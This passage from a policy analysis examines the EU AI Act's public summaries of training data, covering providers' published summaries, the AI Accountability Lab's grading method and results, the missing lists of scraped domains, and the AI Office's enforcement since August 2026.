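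The claim about training stages is weaker, since Recital 107 already mentions "the pre-training and training" of models. The template's categories of sources are close to those in version 2.0, including the division between data licensed from rightsholders and other private databases. But most of these categories are obvious, and the recital also mentions public and private databases. The AI Office had also asked about categories of sources in its consultation, which closed the day before version 2.0 came out.

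The domain list may be the best sign that the blueprint influenced the form itself, although Warso does not claim credit for it. The recital does not mention domains. The January draft combined a top percentage with a separate count for each modality, as the blueprint had since June 2024. The draft's lighter rule for small companies, "top 5 % or 1 000", also resembles the blueprint's "top 5 percent or 100 000 domains". The changes to the dataset threshold also match what Open Future and Mozilla requested.

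The AI Office knew of their work. Sabrina Küspert spoke for the Office on the November 2024 panel alongside Gahntz, and Warso moderated. But the European Commission reports that it took account of comments from 111 stakeholders on the draft, in addition to the consultation replies, and any of them might have proposed a lower threshold or a list of domains. The January slides also include a promise to disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe", an image that the French task force had used a month earlier. The Notice does not credit Open Future or Mozilla, but it does not name any of the organisations that commented, so the omission is little evidence of whether they influenced the template.

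## What providers have published

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a summary took effect for new models. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral with its 3-series models soon afterwards. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Warso and Keller quote what the three companies had written about their training data by that December. OpenAI had published one sentence, saying the data came from the public internet, third-party partners, users, trainers and researchers. Google and Mistral had each written a similar passage. The three companies did not name any datasets or websites in these passages. Warso and Keller point out that all three had acknowledged the duty by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

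### From five documents to eighty

A month later, there were still very few summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a search that found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, which makes image models. The researchers added a "data summary" that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, because it resembled the official template. They had first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply.

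Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which now tracks the summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for 7 August. By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thought should have one but didn't. The number of summaries had doubled in four months, while the share of models without one had risen slightly, from 34% to 37%. Microsoft published 20 of the 80, several of them for older models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which did not need a summary until August 2027. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four.

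Both totals are rough. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. It has since added Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. But it lists Alibaba and Moonshot under neither published nor missing summaries, so its count of 46 missing summaries is probably too low. The count could also be too high, because the lab has to decide when a variant is a separate model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab counts Sol's as missing, though it accepts that one document might legally cover both models if Sol is built on Luna.

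The summaries are also hard to find. There is no central register, and the lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages partly by accident. Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries independently, had found only 11 models from seven providers when he wrote *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* in July 2026. He listed Anthropic and Mistral as companies that had not used the template. Either they published their summaries in the following weeks or he missed them, as a rightsholder easily could.

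### How the assessors grade a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the official template down into 242 checks. An assessor scores each check 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or inadequate, then multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25 based on the information's importance. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the four checks on the list of scraped domains each have a weight of 25, and the check on the format of a date has a weight of 1.

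Each check counts towards one of two grades. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade covers whether readers can access and understand it. A score of 95% earns an A+, 60% a C+ and 40% a D+, and anything under 25% is an F.

The paper describes the overall score as the average of eight section scores. The published results instead use the formula on the methodology page, which divides total points earned by total points available, so sections with many heavily weighted checks count for more. The difference can change a grade. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI's summary gets 47.5% for usefulness, a D+, but a plain average of its eight section scores would be 58%, a C.

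| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small developers that are open about their data received the best grades. The Apertus summary follows the template closely and marks the fields that don't apply, and the assessors recommend it as an example for others. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good summary, as DeepSeek-V4 shows. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness.

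Microsoft's document for Phi-4 does not answer the template's question on the use of public data. Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4's F is a fair description of the document, but it is poor evidence that Microsoft broke the law. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary, and it never labelled this document as one.

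*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. That is true of the workload, but the small teams also have less to disclose. Maynard notes that the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 all answered "no" on user data, commercial licences and their own crawling. A company that uses all three sources has more to disclose and more people who might sue over its answers.

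### How far to trust the grades

Gahntz co-wrote the brief, and Mozilla funded the assessment, as shown in the title of the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. One of the summaries came from Hugging Face, where a contributor to the blueprint works. The assessors therefore have a stake in showing that providers disclose too little. However, they grade against the Commission's template rather than their own, and they publish every check and weight, so a critic can recalculate the results. One assessor scored each of the first five documents and another verified the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but verifying someone else's scores is a weaker safeguard than having two people score independently.

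The assessors say they count optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that go further than required. Two of these checks, worth 20 points each, cover extra domains and the addresses of individual works. The Commission had refused to require a list of works, so if the assessors applied their rule strictly, a provider could complete the official template perfectly and still lose points. They don't seem to apply it that strictly, because GPT-5.5's published scores for scraped data only add up without those two checks.

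A provider can also score well by answering "no". If it says it did not use a kind of data, the assessors remove the follow-up questions from the total. Bria AI says it trains only on licensed data, about which the template has few questions, and in January it had full marks for transparency in six of the eight sections. This scoring is reasonable if the answers are true. An A for transparency means that a provider filled in the form well. The assessors assume the answers are true unless a summary contradicts itself, because nobody outside the company can compare them with the data.

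Those problems mostly make the grades too generous, at least for providers with little to report, so they do not explain the large companies' low grades. The large companies lost points mainly for being vague. In its August review, the lab found that most providers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they had used, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain measures to filter illegal content. Mistral did not name its crawlers, and xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content.

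The official size ranges proved too wide to be informative. Maynard found that SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was in the same top range for text as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### The missing lists of domains

The lab's most important finding in August was that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list of domains. Some providers had no domains to list because they had used only datasets that others had collected, but other providers clearly had some. The lab gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summaries contained no information on scraped domains that could help establish whether it had done so.

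OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, a month after enforcement began, still contains no domain names. The field for them lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". One summary is not enough to tell whether all the others published since August have the same gap.

Other answers in the same document are hard to interpret. OpenAI names one crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company began in December 2015, so the period presumably includes material that someone else originally collected. OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders. It does disclose that it may have trained GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT and Codex users' conversations, depending on their settings. It also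 names three of its earlier models that generated synthetic data, though it does not link to their summaries as the template requires.

GPT-5.5 scored 73% for transparency on scraped data, even though the assessors noted that OpenAI had not properly provided the list of domains. Its usefulness score, 24%, reflects the omission much more clearly.

In December 2025, Warso and Keller attributed such omissions to providers delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish the first complete summary. They added that providers might also be reluctant to admit that they all train on essentially the same public data. They predicted that complete summaries would contain nearly identical lists of top domains.

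Nobody can test the prediction that large providers' lists will be the same until at least two of them publish. It is plausible for the biggest sites, but crawlers don't all have to collect the same pages. Will Orr notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that outsiders do not know how the crawlers run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI find pages or decide which to collect first. If the lists turned out to be the same, the trade-secret objection to publishing them would be hard to sustain. Part of the brief's own case would also be hard to sustain, because a small company would learn little about good sources of data from a list that everyone already uses.

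Since several companies left the official list out altogether, the blueprint's weighted list would probably not have got more out of them without enforcement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office relied on informal dialogue with providers for the first year, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that in January 2026 the Commission signalled it was willing to impose fines if necessary, but was still assessing how the rules applied to newer models.

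The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

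These requests covered at least the missing summaries. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had been contacted. By Virkkunen's description, a company that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions might not have received a request on this subject.

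If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not replying. It can also order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine the company for breaking the rules themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents. This suggests that the Office has to divide its attention between summaries and more urgent problems.

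Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. The whistleblower channel may matter more for the summaries, because an employee who worked on the data is one of the few people who could recognise a false answer.

### Whether more detail would bring accountability

Even complete summaries might achieve less than Open Future and Mozilla hope. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps, the first of which is between a law's goals and the information it requires. No law they reviewed lets people search a training set for their own work or data, and neither does the blueprint.

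The second gap is between what the law requires and how it is enforced. US food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, offer a comparison. When the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. The EU is better placed, with one responsible office and large fines. But it is very hard to verify a description of training data from the finished model, while a food inspector can test the food itself. A model can learn from a text without repeating it, and when sources overlap, it is hard to tell which one the model learned from. Regulators may therefore need access to the data itself.

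The blueprint includes no audit or other way to check providers' answers, which is a serious problem for its most detailed fields. A provider could report that licensed books made up 6% of its data when the true share was 2%, and no reader would be able to tell. False answers carry a legal risk, and an insider or a regulator can disprove a precise answer more easily than a vague one, which is an argument for detail. But precision also gives potential litigants more information to use. Writing about California's similar law, Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer a penalty for poor disclosure to greater liability under copyright or privacy law. The EU's higher fines weaken that incentive only if companies expect to pay them.

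The third gap is between disclosure and any change in how developers or the public behave. Shen and colleagues cite research in which most people found mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. This objection is weaker here because, under the brief's proposal, the main readers would be publishers, researchers and consumer organisations, who have more expertise and a reason to use it. They still need a legal remedy if they find a problem, and the AI Act gives individuals no explicit right to sue over a bad summary.

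Orr raises a different doubt about detail, arguing that knowing what is in a dataset does not explain why developers included it, and that documentation written afterwards makes improvised choices look orderly. The blueprint's questions on crawling and filtering partly address this. But the questions that Open Future and Mozilla dropped in version 2.0 include the one closest to his concern, which asked why each dataset suited its purpose.
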